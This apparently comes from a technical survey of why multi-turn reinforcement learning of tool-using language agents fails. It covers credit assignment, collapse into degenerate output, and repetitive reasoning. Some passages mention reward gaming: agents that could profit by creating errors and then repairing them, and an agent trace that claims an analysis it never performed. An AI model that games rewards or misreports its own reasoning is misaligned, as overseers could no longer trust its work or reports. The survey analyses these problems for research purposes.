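Many trainers average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which gives a 1,600-token trajectory eight times the weight of a 200-token one. Suppose the correct trajectories in the example have 200 tokens each, the incorrect one has 1,600, and tool tokens make up 10% of each trajectory. The table gives the total tool credit under four combinations of normalisation and weighting.

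| Rewards normalised over | Weight in the update | Tool credit |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Equal per token | −0.067 |
| Turns | Equal per trajectory | +0.031 |
| Trajectories | Equal per token | −0.110 |
| Trajectories | Equal per trajectory | 0 |

Turn-level normalisation therefore does not cause the problem. When every token has equal weight, it reduces the penalty, because a long failed trajectory lowers the mean reward it is compared with.

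*When Credit Turns Against Tools* measured the effect of weighting in one training run, in which Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. The study computed tool credit twice for each of 500 training batches, using the same advantages but weighting either trajectories or tokens equally. Credit was negative in 8.2% of batches when trajectories had equal weight and in 80.8% when tokens did. Switching from trajectory to token weighting changed credit from positive to negative in 368 batches (73.6%) and from negative to positive in only five.

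This calculation compares the first two rows of the table, and the second row is an odd baseline because its turn-level advantages add up to zero over turns, but every trajectory gets equal weight. When failures have more turns, this leaves a surplus of positive credit for tokens of any kind. Normalising over trajectories as well would remove the surplus, and in the example it brings tool credit down to zero. Part of the 73.6% may therefore come from the mismatch between normalisation and weighting. The mismatch probably doesn't explain all of it, because 109 of the sign changes fell in the first 200 batches, when correct and incorrect trajectories made almost the same number of calls on average.

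The study applies the two weightings to batches from the same run. A more direct test would be to train a model with equal weight per trajectory and check whether it keeps calling tools. The study also trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips dividing by the standard deviation and replaces response length with a constant divisor. This raised average accuracy only from 28.63% to 29.04%. But dividing by a constant still counts every token equally, so long failures keep their extra weight.

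### Retries after a failed call

Retries alone can produce the imbalance. Suppose the incorrect trajectory began with a 20-token call, like the others, but the call raised an error and the model retried twice, using 70 tokens each time. If it had given its wrong answer straight after the first call, correct and incorrect trajectories would both have 10 tool tokens per turn, and the total credit would be zero. The two retries bring it to −147. Even 20-token retries would bring it to about −24, because the answer turn contains no tool tokens and is a smaller part of a longer trajectory. The last retry may have run correctly, with the mistake coming later in the model's reasoning, but it still gets −1.225.

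At step 500 of the 3-billion-parameter run, the model called the tool again in the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls and 11.9% of successful ones. It wrote a median of 2,048 further tokens after a failed first call, compared with 107 after a successful one. For four models solving mathematics problems, retries were also more common in trajectories that ended with a wrong answer (31% to 89%) than in correct ones (12% to 51%). Hard problems could cause both the failed calls and the wrong answers, so these figures don't show that retrying does harm.

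Some of the penalty on retries may be justified. *PruneTIR* (2026), a study of failed tool calls during reasoning, found that when models do fix an error, they mostly do so within a few turns. Other attempts get stuck until they reach the turn limit without an answer. A trainer would want to discourage the tenth attempt at the same broken call, but outcome-only training gives it the same advantage as a successful repair in the same trajectory.

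### Stable tool use, failing calls

Despite negative tool credit, the model in the 3-billion-parameter run did not learn to avoid tools. Validation accuracy rose to 38.95% at step 200 and then fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model trained without tools. Over the same period, the model used tools slightly more often, but its calls succeeded less often.

| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
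|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with at least one call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct trajectory | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect trajectory | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool tokens per turn, correct minus incorrect | −24 | −122 |

The worked example suggests one reason tool use stayed stable. If every first call has 20 tokens, the four first calls together get 60 × 0.816 − 20 × 1.225, or about +24. The retries get about −171. An update like this encourages the model to call the tool once and discourages it from calling again. Fewer repeat calls wouldn't lower the tool-use rate, which measures only whether a trajectory contains at least one call. But this doesn't explain why incorrect trajectories came to contain more calls.

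It is also hard to tell cause from effect in this run. If the model writes worse code for some other reason, more calls fail, the model retries more often, and tool credit becomes more negative. The gap in tool tokens was already negative in 173 of the first 200 batches, before validation accuracy began to decline. The model can therefore learn while the gap is negative, at least when the gap is small.

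Other runs developed differently. When Dong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with GRPO, both the number of tool calls and the length of its responses declined throughout training. In Deng and colleagues' run, the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant while the model assigned less and less probability to its own correct responses. Counting tool calls would not have revealed the problem in this run or in the Python run.

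### TACA

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), which adds three components to MT-GRPO.

Advantage Projection computes the mean advantage of all tool tokens in a group. If the mean is negative, it subtracts that mean from each tool token's advantage, which raises the mean to zero. In the example, the mean is −147 / 220 ≈ −0.668. The advantage of tool tokens therefore rises from +0.816 to +1.484 in correct trajectories and from −1.225 to −0.557 in the incorrect one. Tool tokens in the incorrect trajectory still have a negative advantage, and the difference between their advantage and that of tool tokens in correct trajectories stays the same. The advantages of the reasoning and answer tokens don't change.

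Decision Contrast compares attempts that used a tool with attempts at the same prompt that answered directly. It computes

U = n / (n + η) × (mean reward with tools − mean reward without)

where n is the size of the smaller set and η controls how far to distrust a comparison based on few attempts. Suppose six attempts use the tool and three of them succeed, while two attempts answer directly and both fail. With η set to 2 for illustration, U is 2/4 × 0.5 = 0.25. TACA adds a multiple of U to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. If direct answers earn more, the signs reverse. If every attempt uses a tool, as in the worked example, U is zero.

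Supervised Replay stores tool-call turns from trajectories with a correct final answer and keeps training the model to reproduce these calls in their original context. It draws up to 32 stored turns for each update. It checks only that the final answer was correct, so the stored calls can include ones that failed.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | MT-GRPO | TACA |
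|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.63% | 33.24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.90% | 43.51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.59% | 45.97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.61% | 15.17% |

On programming problems, TACA raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average unit-test score from 41.98 to 53.70, although more than half of this gain came from one of the four problem sources. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, TACA raised the success rate from 56.8% to 67.2%. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same state, reached 65.0%.

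Removing one component at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its average to 30.27% without Advantage Projection, 30.58% without Decision Contrast and 30.21% without Supervised Replay. All three versions still beat MT-GRPO. The three losses add up to 8.66 points, more than the total gain of 4.61, so the components seem to depend on each other. No version used Advantage Projection alone, so it's unclear how much correcting negative tool credit achieves by itself. Sampling 32 answers per question makes each score more precise, but all the training used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

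The evidence that TACA prevents the decline in working calls is weaker than the evidence that it raises accuracy. Over the first 100 steps of training the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 86.3% of calls ran successfully under TACA and 79.5% under ReTool, another method for training models to use code. But the ReTool model made only 730 calls, against 54,924 under TACA, and the decline in the larger model's run came after step 200. In the accuracy comparison, MT-GRPO also finished above GRPO without tools for both the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, so at those sizes TACA was not improving on a run that had fallen below its tool-free reference.

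### Could higher tool credit protect useless calls?

Advantage Projection doesn't check whether a call was useful. In the example, a pointless call in the correct trajectory gets +1.484 instead of +0.816, and a broken call in the incorrect one has its penalty cut by more than half. Outcome-only training already has this problem in successful attempts. *TACO* (2026), a study of credit for code tools, points out that training reinforces the code whenever the trajectory ends correctly, even if the code contributed nothing. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) gives an example from a share-price task, where a perfect final summary outweighed the penalty for inefficient tool calls. It avoids this by computing separate advantages for the tool calls and the summary, which requires a separate reward for tool use.

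Useless calls are probably common too. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared agents that work with images against a reference without tools, and found that most tool calls came on problems the reference already answered correctly. Over the first 100 steps, 76% of TACA's trajectories used the tool and 48.1% were correct. Under ReTool, only 1.5% used it, but 49.2% were correct. Many of TACA's early calls on the training problems may therefore have been unnecessary, although TACA scored higher on the held-out benchmarks. Decision Contrast can discourage tool use where direct answers do better, but it has no effect when both do equally well, so it doesn't penalise redundant calls.

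Dong and colleagues tested a more selective way to raise credit. Their method, TAPO, looks for calls in failed attempts that resemble calls in successful attempts at the same question, and reduces the penalty on these calls only. The new advantage is

min(A + β × similarity × support × A*, 0)

where A is the failed trajectory's advantage, A* is the average advantage of the matching successful calls, support is the share of successful attempts that made such a call, and β sets the strength. For the first search in the Danish example, similarity and support are both 1. With β at 0.25, the penalty shrinks from −0.58 to −0.14. With β at 0.8, it disappears, and the cap at zero stops it from becoming a reward.

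On seven benchmarks, plain GRPO averaged 56.27% and TAPO up to 61.18%. When Dong and colleagues left out the support factor, with β at 1, the average fell from 59.71% to 55.00%, which is lower than with no correction. Without the factor, a call that appeared in only one lucky success gets as much protection as one that appeared in every success. This is the clearest sign that protecting tool calls too freely can do harm, but it comes from a different method and doesn't show that Advantage Projection has the same effect.

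Rewarding retries carries a similar risk, because an agent that gets credit for every error it repairs can gain by making errors and then fixing them. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) tries to avoid this by treating new errors, the later consequences of old ones, missed corrections and successful corrections separately.

### Giving each turn its own credit

A more general solution is to score turns as well as outcomes. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gives one such formula, also called MT-GRPO but different from the method above. It standardises each turn's reward against the same turn in other attempts. The advantage at turn k is the sum of these standardised rewards from turn k onwards, plus the standardised outcome. Suppose a good first search has a standardised reward of +1.5, later turns add nothing, and the attempt fails,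 with a standardised outcome of −0.58. The search's advantage is then 1.5 − 0.58 = +0.92, so training encourages it despite the wrong answer, provided that the turn rewards distinguish good searches from bad ones.

The turn reward can come from several sources. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) bases it on tool feedback and signals such as correct formatting, and reports clear gains over GRPO with one advantage per trajectory. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses information gain, the change in the probability of the correct answer after a turn. Across three models and seven search benchmarks, this method improved on existing ones by an average of 1.75 points on questions that need several searches and 1.69 on simpler ones. The paper reports only marginal gains from GiGPO, because two attempts at a search task rarely pass through exactly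 the same state. These results measure accuracy, so they don't establish whether turn-level credit prevents the decline in working calls.

Deng and colleagues did test their remedy on runs that collapsed. It leaves the negative credit in failed attempts unchanged and adds a loss term only to attempts with an advantage of zero or more. If an update lowers the total probability of one of the model's responses in such an attempt, the term penalises the tokens whose probability fell. They trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Under plain GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps, ending with gradient spikes from unlikely tokens. With the extra term, none collapsed. The average score of the 3-billion-parameter instruct model rose from 0.336 to 0.441, but the lower figure comes from the best checkpoint in Jin and colleagues' earlier work, not a matched run.

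For search agents, then, protecting the calls in successful attempts may be enough to keep training stable, without raising the credit of calls in failed ones. It is unclear whether this would also work for the Python agents, because *When Credit Turns Against Tools* doesn't include this remedy in its comparisons.

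## Why do turns degenerate into malformed or empty output?

An agent looking for the Danish king might end its message halfway through a query or trail off into a paragraph of unrelated words. Incentives to stop early don't explain such turns, because they neither avoid a penalty nor earn partial credit. Studies of failed training runs have proposed other causes: unfamiliar tool output, training that inflates the probability of formatting tokens, and updates that make even correct responses less probable.

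### Unfamiliar tool output

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to solve mathematics problems with Python. They attribute degenerate turns to interpreter output that looks unlike most of the model's pretraining text, such as an error trace or a fraction with sixteen digits above and below the line. The trainer excludes this output from the loss, but the model still reads it before writing its next turn. In their explanation, unusual text in the context makes the model spread its probability over more tokens, so it samples improbable ones more often. These tokens join the context too, which drifts further from the pretraining text with each turn.

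Sometimes the improbable token is the end-of-sequence token. If it has a probability of 0.0001 at each position, a 1,000-token response has about a 10% chance of ending too soon. At 0.001, the chance is 63%. The turn is then void in the strict sense, with neither complete code nor a final answer. Partial code and repetitive text can also produce void turns.

Xue and colleagues plotted the token probabilities of one trajectory, which were high in the first turn, fell in parts of the second and third, and were extremely low in the fourth, which was nonsense. In another trace, on a problem about circles in a triangle, the code returned 4822752356869193/2251799813685248. The model then reworked the geometry in prose, wrote neither code nor an answer, and drifted into strings of loosely related words. This model had been trained with a filter that discarded trajectories with void turns, so the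 filter does not remove the behaviour completely.

To isolate the cause, Xue and colleagues compared multi-turn training with a version in which the model wrote only one response, which could include code. Single-turn training was stable and reached higher performance, while multi-turn training collapsed with repeated gradient spikes. This fits their explanation, because the single-turn model never writes after reading tool output. But multi-turn attempts are also longer and involve more decisions, which could contribute to the collapse. A better control would keep the number of turns the same and replace the interpreter's output with text familiar to the model.

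### How an improbable token affects the update

Xue and colleagues also derived how strongly one token pulls on the model's logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Leaving out the average over the group, the size of the gradient for a sampled token c is

(1 / N) × ρ × g × |A| × √(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

- N is the number of tokens the model wrote in the trajectory.
- ρ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one.
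- g is 0 if clipping switches the token off and 1 otherwise.
- |A| is the size of the trajectory's advantage, ignoring its sign.
- P(c) is the current probability of the sampled token, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary.

The table gives the value of the square root for three invented cases.

| Probability of the sampled token | Other tokens | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | One alternative at 0.05 | 0.07 |
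| 0.001 | 999 equally likely alternatives | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | One alternative at 0.999 | 1.41 |

The improbable token in the last row has the largest effect, about 20 times that of the likely one, because the model had put most of its probability on a different token. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026), a study of token-level credit, cites earlier findings that low-probability tokens in low-entropy distributions like this one are main causes of instability. It also cites evidence that rare tokens keep a model exploring, so a trainer can't simply suppress them all.

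The square root never exceeds √2, or about 1.41, so it cannot cause an explosion alone, but the ratio ρ can. Trainers often make several updates from one batch of trajectories, and updates for other attempts may raise the probability of a token from a failed attempt. If that probability rises from 0.001 to 0.02, ρ is 20 and the square root is about 1.39, so their product is 27.7. That is roughly 390 times the 0.07 for the likely token, whose ratio cannot exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Clipping does not prevent this, because in a failed attempt it acts only when the ratio falls.

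Xue and colleagues capped the norm of the whole gradient at 1. This cap shrinks every part of the update by the same factor, so a few improbable tokens can still determine most of its direction. However, training remained unstable when they masked the least probable tokens or those with the highest ratios. They attribute this to thresholds that are hard to tune, but another possible explanation is that these tokens are not the whole cause.

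*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the ratio matters. Its method gives every token in a turn the same ratio, the geometric mean of the individual ratios. If one token in a 50-token turn has a ratio of 20 and the others have a ratio of 1, the shared ratio is 20^(1/50), or about 1.06. Sharing the ratio made both the gradient and the success rate more stable when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model was trained on search questions.

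### Control tokens that displace the message

Many models mark the start and end of a tool call with special tags and finish each message with a special token. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports runs in which training made these control tokens so probable that the model's whole output shrank to an opening tool-call tag followed immediately by the end-of-message token.

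The experiments used BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated services over several user requests. The training set contained 300 tasks: 100 ordinary ones, 100 with a missing function and 100 with a missing parameter. A fourth category, with long contexts, appeared only in the evaluation. The reward was 1 if both the final state of the services and the sequence of calls passed a check against a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off. Each trained for 300 steps.

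Reinforcement learning without demonstrations lowered the Qwen2.5 model's average score from 3.5 to 0 and the Qwen3 model's from 12.5 to 1.5. The lower scores come from the final checkpoint, so a model may have done better earlier in the run. To track the decline, Hao and colleagues sorted outputs into four states.

| State | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | A valid call between matching tags |
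| Healthy response | Ordinary text without tool tags, then the end-of-message token |
| Text pollution | Unclosed or stray tags, or an end-of-message token inside a call |
| Collapsed | An opening tag and then immediately the end-of-message token |

The Qwen2.5 model at first kept tool calls clearly separate from ordinary text. Stray tags then appeared in its text, and collapsed outputs later dominated. Their exact share is uncertain because an appendix defines collapse differently, as output containing only the end-of-message token.

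The best evidence that the model kept some of its skill comes from ACEBench, a second benchmark that Hao and colleagues ran with two tool-call formats.

| Format | Untrained Qwen2.5 model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ACEBench's own template | 26.00 | 24.75 |
| Qwen's native format, used in training | 31.6 | 0.0 |

If the model had forgotten how to choose a function and fill in its arguments, it should have failed in both formats. It did not, but this shows only that it kept these simpler skills. On the multi-turn part of ACEBench, the model scored 0 in the benchmark's own template both before and after training, so it had no multi-turn skill to lose there.

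It is less clear why training amplified the control tokens. Hao and colleagues attribute it to a lack of supervision over structure, and suggest in their appendix that the model cuts the interaction short to maximise reward or avoid penalties. But the reward contains no penalty, and an empty output cannot complete a task that needs a tool call. The reward also gave little guidance at first, because at a success rate of 3.5%, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 75% of the time. Tasks with a missing parameter may have contributed. In these tasks, the agent should ask the user for the parameter before making any call. An empty message makes no call either, so a successful attempt might contain one and reinforce it. Testing this would require tracing which trajectories raised the probability of the end-of-message token.

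Some of the failures in Qwen3 may come from its template rather than from reinforcement learning in general. To keep reasoning off, the trainer inserted an empty reasoning block before each action during sampling and removed it for the update. If it then computed token probabilities without the block, the ratio ρ compared the same token's probabilities in two different contexts. Hao and colleagues attribute a collapse that followed supervised training to inconsistent use of this block.

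### Correct responses that lose probability

The search runs of Deng and colleagues also collapsed, but they trace the failure to a problem called lazy likelihood displacement, in which training fails to make correct responses more probable or even makes them less so. For a turn y, they measure the change in log-probability across an update:

Δ = ln P_new(y | context) − ln P_old(y | context)

Displacement occurs when Δ, summed over all the model's turns in a correct response, is at most ε, a small or non-positive constant. For example, attempt 1 at the Danish question has an advantage of +1.73, so the update should make it more probable. If its log-probability instead falls from −20 to −21, the update has divided its probability by about 2.7.

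Training on one attempt can change token probabilities in another because all attempts share the same parameters. The square root in Xue and colleagues' formula is the length of the model's prediction error, a vector with one entry per possible token. Deng and colleagues' theorem also involves these errors, but it depends on how much those in correct and incorrect attempts overlap. If both kinds of attempt contain the same token in a similar context, penalizing it in the incorrect attempt also lowers its probability in the correct one.

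The effect is larger when the model spreads probability more evenly across tokens. If the shared token has a probability of 0.95 and its only alternative 0.05, the overlap is 0.005. If both have a probability of 0.5, the overlap is 0.5, or 100 times as large. The credit from correct attempts grows in the same way, so correct responses lose probability only where penalties outweigh this credit. According to the theorem, this is more likely when incorrect responses are improbable and closely resemble correct ones.

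Two training attempts show how closely a rewarded attempt can resemble an unrewarded one. The question was who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League. Both attempts ran nearly the same search and read mostly the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland". Only the first answer earned a reward, so GRPO gave the two searches opposite credit.

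Deng and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which correct responses lose probability, the model becomes less confident, penalties for improbable incorrect responses have more effect, and correct responses lose still more probability. In the run they analyse, the probability of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. It declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward kept rising and the gradient stayed stable. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply and the gradient surged.

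They also tested whether a single update can make correct answers less likely. At several stages of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they took the first 50 training questions, sampled eight attempts at each and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each of these questions, they reset the model, applied one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the question's correct answers. Between steps 120 and 140, the log-probability fell on average for more than half of the questions.

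This is stronger evidence than the training curves because each update used attempts at only one question, so updates for other questions could not have caused the decrease. However, the sample was small, and real updates combine many questions. The experiment also doesn't include an update without the incorrect attempts, which would show directly whether their penalties caused the decrease.

### A penalty for lost probability

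LLDS, the loss term that kept these search runs stable, follows from this diagnosis. Suppose a turn in a correct attempt has three tokens, and an update lowers the log-probability of two of them by 0.3 and 0.1 and raises the third by 0.2. The turn's total log-probability has fallen by 0.2, so LLDS penalises the two decreases, which add up to 0.4. If the third token had risen by 0.5, there would be no penalty, because the turn would have become more probable overall. The trainer averages these penalties over tokens and multiplies the result by a weight λ.

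Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at around step 200 when trained without LLDS. A λ of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a λ of 0.2 prevented it through step 500, where the published curve ends. The table gives average exact-match scores on seven question-answering datasets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
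| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 0.212 | 0.374 |

The Qwen baselines again come from *Search-R1*. Checking each turn separately worked slightly better than the alternatives. Deng and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter base model on a single dataset, and it averaged 0.332 with per-turn checks, 0.323 when the penalty depended on the whole response, and 0.321 when the penalty applied to every token that lost probability.

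Stable training alone did not produce multi-turn search. With LLDS, the 3-billion-parameter base model still made only one search per question. To discourage premature answers, Deng and colleagues then weakened the protection for answer tokens until the model averaged two valid searches per question. The model went on to make more than two searches per question, and its average score rose from 0.360 to 0.440.

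The success of LLDS doesn't establish that displacement was the original cause. Limiting how far the probability of good responses can fall also makes it harder for the model to drift into low-probability text, so the same penalty might help even if unfamiliar tool output had started the problem.

### Where the explanations fit together

All three processes could occur in the same run. Unfamiliar tool output makes the next turn less probable, and improbable tokens in failed attempts can then increase the penalties on correct ones. Deng and colleagues found support for the first step in both the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruct models, where a response was less probable the more rounds of tool use came before it.

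In a failed PPO run by Li and colleagues, the ratios of format-related tokens varied widely at steps 243 and 247. After step 250, the model increasingly broke the required output format, and the gradient then exploded. Improbable formatting tokens might therefore break the format before the gradient is large enough to notice.

One of Deng and colleagues' arguments against the tool-output explanation is that it doesn't explain why PPO stays stable. This run also weakens that argument, because PPO, though often more stable than GRPO, collapsed on a search task with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The run reused older trajectories for later updates, so it may not represent all PPO training.

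### Where they predict different things

Deng and colleagues found that the first turn was initially more probable than the second, but its probability declined faster and fell below the second's at around step 110. If tool output started the drift, the first turn should have been the safest, because the agent had not yet read any. In one attempt to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the agent wrote a long stretch of nonsense before its first search, so tool output in that attempt could not have caused it. Explosive updates from later turns could have damaged the first turn indirectly, but the gradient was still stable when the decline began.

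The control-token explanation is also incomplete. Xue and colleagues did not use a chat template, to avoid unfamiliar special tokens, and marked code with ordinary text. Their multi-turn training still collapsed, so collapse does not require confusion between special tool-call tags, although the end-of-sequence token could have played a part.

The runs also differ in entropy. In Deng and colleagues' runs, entropy rose sharply before the collapse as the model's predictions became less certain. But Xue, Zheng and colleagues report in an online account of their work that entropy collapsed alongside the gradient explosions. The failure in Hao and colleagues' runs should also lower entropy, because one short sequence takes most of the probability. The three groups may therefore be explaining different failures.

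A large gradient doesn't identify the underlying problem, because several problems can produce one. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, the gradient norm of a 7-billion-parameter search agent under GRPO rose above 80 and then became undefined. The cause could also lie in the training software. Many trainers generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, link this mismatch to sudden collapse and consider it particularly acute in agent training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's current parameters and that smaller updates can suppress it. A method that restrains updates might therefore work partly by reducing the mismatch.

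### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would train the same model on the same task, changing one thing at a time. The expected results below assume that only one explanation is correct.

| Change to training | Tool output is the cause | Control tokens are the cause | Displacement is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword tool output so that the model finds it probable | Prevents collapse | Little effect | May delay collapse |
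| Have the surrounding program write tags and message endings | Little effect on the drift | Prevents collapse | Little effect |
| Remove penalties from turns that failed and correct attempts share | Little effect | Little effect | Prevents collapse |

For the last change, an experimenter could use the matching method from *TAPO* to identify shared turns. Each version would need several training runs, with the same program computing token probabilities for generation and updates. At regular checkpoints, the experimenter would measure the probability the model assigns to each turn in a fixed set of correct responses, and test the model in a second tool-call format. The order in which these measurements change matters as much as whether the run collapses, because a gradient explosion can eventually worsen all of them.

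Replacing real search results with model-written text may not be enough to prevent collapse. Deng and colleagues list ZeroSearch, where a language model writes the search results, among the systems in which GRPO collapsed. However, text from one model can still be unusual for another.

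## How do agents come to repeat the same reasoning and actions?

An agent can write complete sentences and valid tool calls that are nearly the same for every question. Training can cause this because the model generates its own training data. If one way of reasoning earns slightly more reward than the others, the update makes it more likely, and it fills more of the next batch. The alternatives then appear less often, so there is less data to show whether one of them has become better.

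Suppose some attempts at the Danish question open with "One search will do" and others with a three-step plan. Early in training, the agent carries out long plans badly, so the short opening succeeds 50% of the time and the plan 30%. If a share q of attempts use the short opening, the average reward is 0.3 + 0.2q, and attempts with the short opening beat it by 0.2(1 − q). Multiplying by how often they occur gives the total push towards the short opening, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation:

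0.2 × q(1 − q)

Later the agent gets better at searching, and the plan would succeed 70% of the time. The push is as strong as before but now points away from the short opening. Its effect depends on how common the short opening has become by then.

| Share using the short opening | Push away from it | Groups of 16 with no plan | Batches of 8 groups with no plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
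| 90% | 0.018 | 18.5% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 0.0020 | 85.1% | 27.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.0002 | 98.4% | 88.0% |

When 99% of attempts open without a plan, the correction is about a 25th of its size at 50%, and more than a quarter of batches contain no plan. Attempts in a group without a plan may still earn different rewards, but not because of how they open. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor, q(1 − q), for any action that raises the risk of failure. A good habit takes over in the same way, so a loss of variety is not harmful in itself.

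### The RAGEN experiments

Wang and colleagues base their account of the echo trap on agents trained in four environments.

| Environment | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose one of two arms, judging by their names | 0.15 for certain from one arm; 1 with a 25% chance from the other |
| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target in a small grid, without being able to pull it back | +10 for finishing, +1 for a box on target, −1 for a box off target, −0.1 per action |
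| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice, where a move goes as intended a third of the time | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |
| WebShop | Search a simulated shop and buy a product that fits a request | Depends on the purchase |

The Bandit task takes one turn, and the others take several. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 instruct model with 0.5 billion parameters on the first three tasks and the 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop. Each batch had 8 prompts, with 16 trajectories per prompt. Training ran for up to 200 rounds of sampling and updating, or 100 on WebShop, where long contexts made it slow. They tested the agents on 256 fixed prompts per environment.

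| Environment | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Collapsed, but later and after better results | Collapsed |
| Sokoban | Collapsed, but later and after better results | Collapsed |
| Frozen Lake | Collapsed | More stable |
| WebShop | Improved | Improved |

The paper attributes PPO's advantage on Bandit and Sokoban to its critic, which gives smoother estimates of reward. On Frozen Lake, similar positions can lead to very different outcomes, which makes reward hard for the critic to estimate and may have destabilised PPO. The paper suggests that WebShop went well because the model started with a high reward and could draw on its existing knowledge of language. One caption mentions collapse in all four tasks, but the results section describes WebShop as a success under both algorithms.

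### Before and after

In the Bandit example, the arms are called Dragon and Phoenix. In one trace from before training, the agent linked Dragon with patience and reliability and Phoenix with speed and creativity. In another, it reasoned that the names suggested different reward distributions and that Phoenix probably gave higher rewards. By step 150, the agent wrote some version of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" in all the traces and then chose Dragon. In one of them, it claimed to have analysed both arms but included no analysis.

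Dragon is the better arm, with an average reward of 0.25 compared with 0.15 for the other, so the agent gives the right answer in the late traces, but with no reasoning behind it. The traces are therefore good evidence that its reasoning had become uniform, but weak evidence that this made its choices worse.

Reasoning also became shorter. On Bandit, it fell from an average of 66.0 tokens before training to 17.6 at step 200, and on Sokoban from 307.1 to 89.5. In a version of Bandit where the names pointed to the wrong arm, it fell less, from 68.8 to 30.7. Some of the shortening may therefore have happened because the ordinary version required little reasoning.

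### Is the echo trap a multi-turn problem?

The echo trap can occur in single-turn training, and training over several turns doesn't always cause it. The main illustration in *RAGEN* is a single-turn task, and one of the paper's three multi-turn tasks did not collapse. *RAGEN* therefore doesn't support the clean division drawn by Shi and colleagues, who describe PPO and GRPO as stable in single-turn training and often unstable over several turns, and who present the echo trap as a central cause of multi-turn collapse.

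Shi and colleagues argue that a reward of 0 or 1 is the same for sound reasoning and a lucky success. Their own explanation doesn't require several turns either, because an agent can choose a single arm for a bad reason and still win.

WebShop is a weaker counterexample than Bandit because its model was six times larger, its starting reward was higher, and its training was half as long. The Bandit agent trained with PPO was still improving at step 100, where WebShop training ended, so a longer WebShop run might also have collapsed. Having several turns could still make the problem worse, because each turn adds a chance for bad reasoning to be rewarded when the attempt succeeds. In one three-turn Sokoban attempt, the agent planned to "push the target", which the rules don't allow, and misdescribed its next moves too, but it still got the box onto the target.

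A proper test would vary only the number of turns, keeping the model, training length and starting success rate the same. The single-turn comparison by Xue and colleagues came closer to this, but their multi-turn runs did not fail through uniform reasoning.

### Longer attempts and a higher score

*EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses "echo trap" in a different sense. In its system, an AI agent studies training logs, proposes changes and recommends which runs to keep, while humans approve the expensive steps. In one set of runs, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to fix software by searching files, editing code and running tests. The score is the percentage of valid attempts that pass hidden tests, with eight attempts at each of 77 held-out tasks.

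| Step | Score | Average turns | Attempts over 70 turns | Filtered attempts | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 35.7 | 7.8% | 23 | 0.59 |
| 75 | 29.71 | 36–37 | not given | not given | not given |
| 125 | 33.28 | 76.3 | 60.7% | 194 | 0.45 |

The score rose by 3.57 points while attempts became twice as long. Elsewhere in the paper, paired comparisons on the same 77 tasks have 95% intervals of about ±2 points, so chance in the evaluation probably doesn't explain the whole rise. However, all training used a single seed. Chen and colleagues rejected this run as degenerate and kept another that scored lower, at 31.49.

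Their filter looks for three kinds of failure:

- **Abandonment** is an attempt of at most 3 turns with no edit.
- **Idle failure** is an attempt with no edit and a correctness reward of zero.
- **Echo trap** is an attempt of more than 60 turns with a correctness reward of zero.

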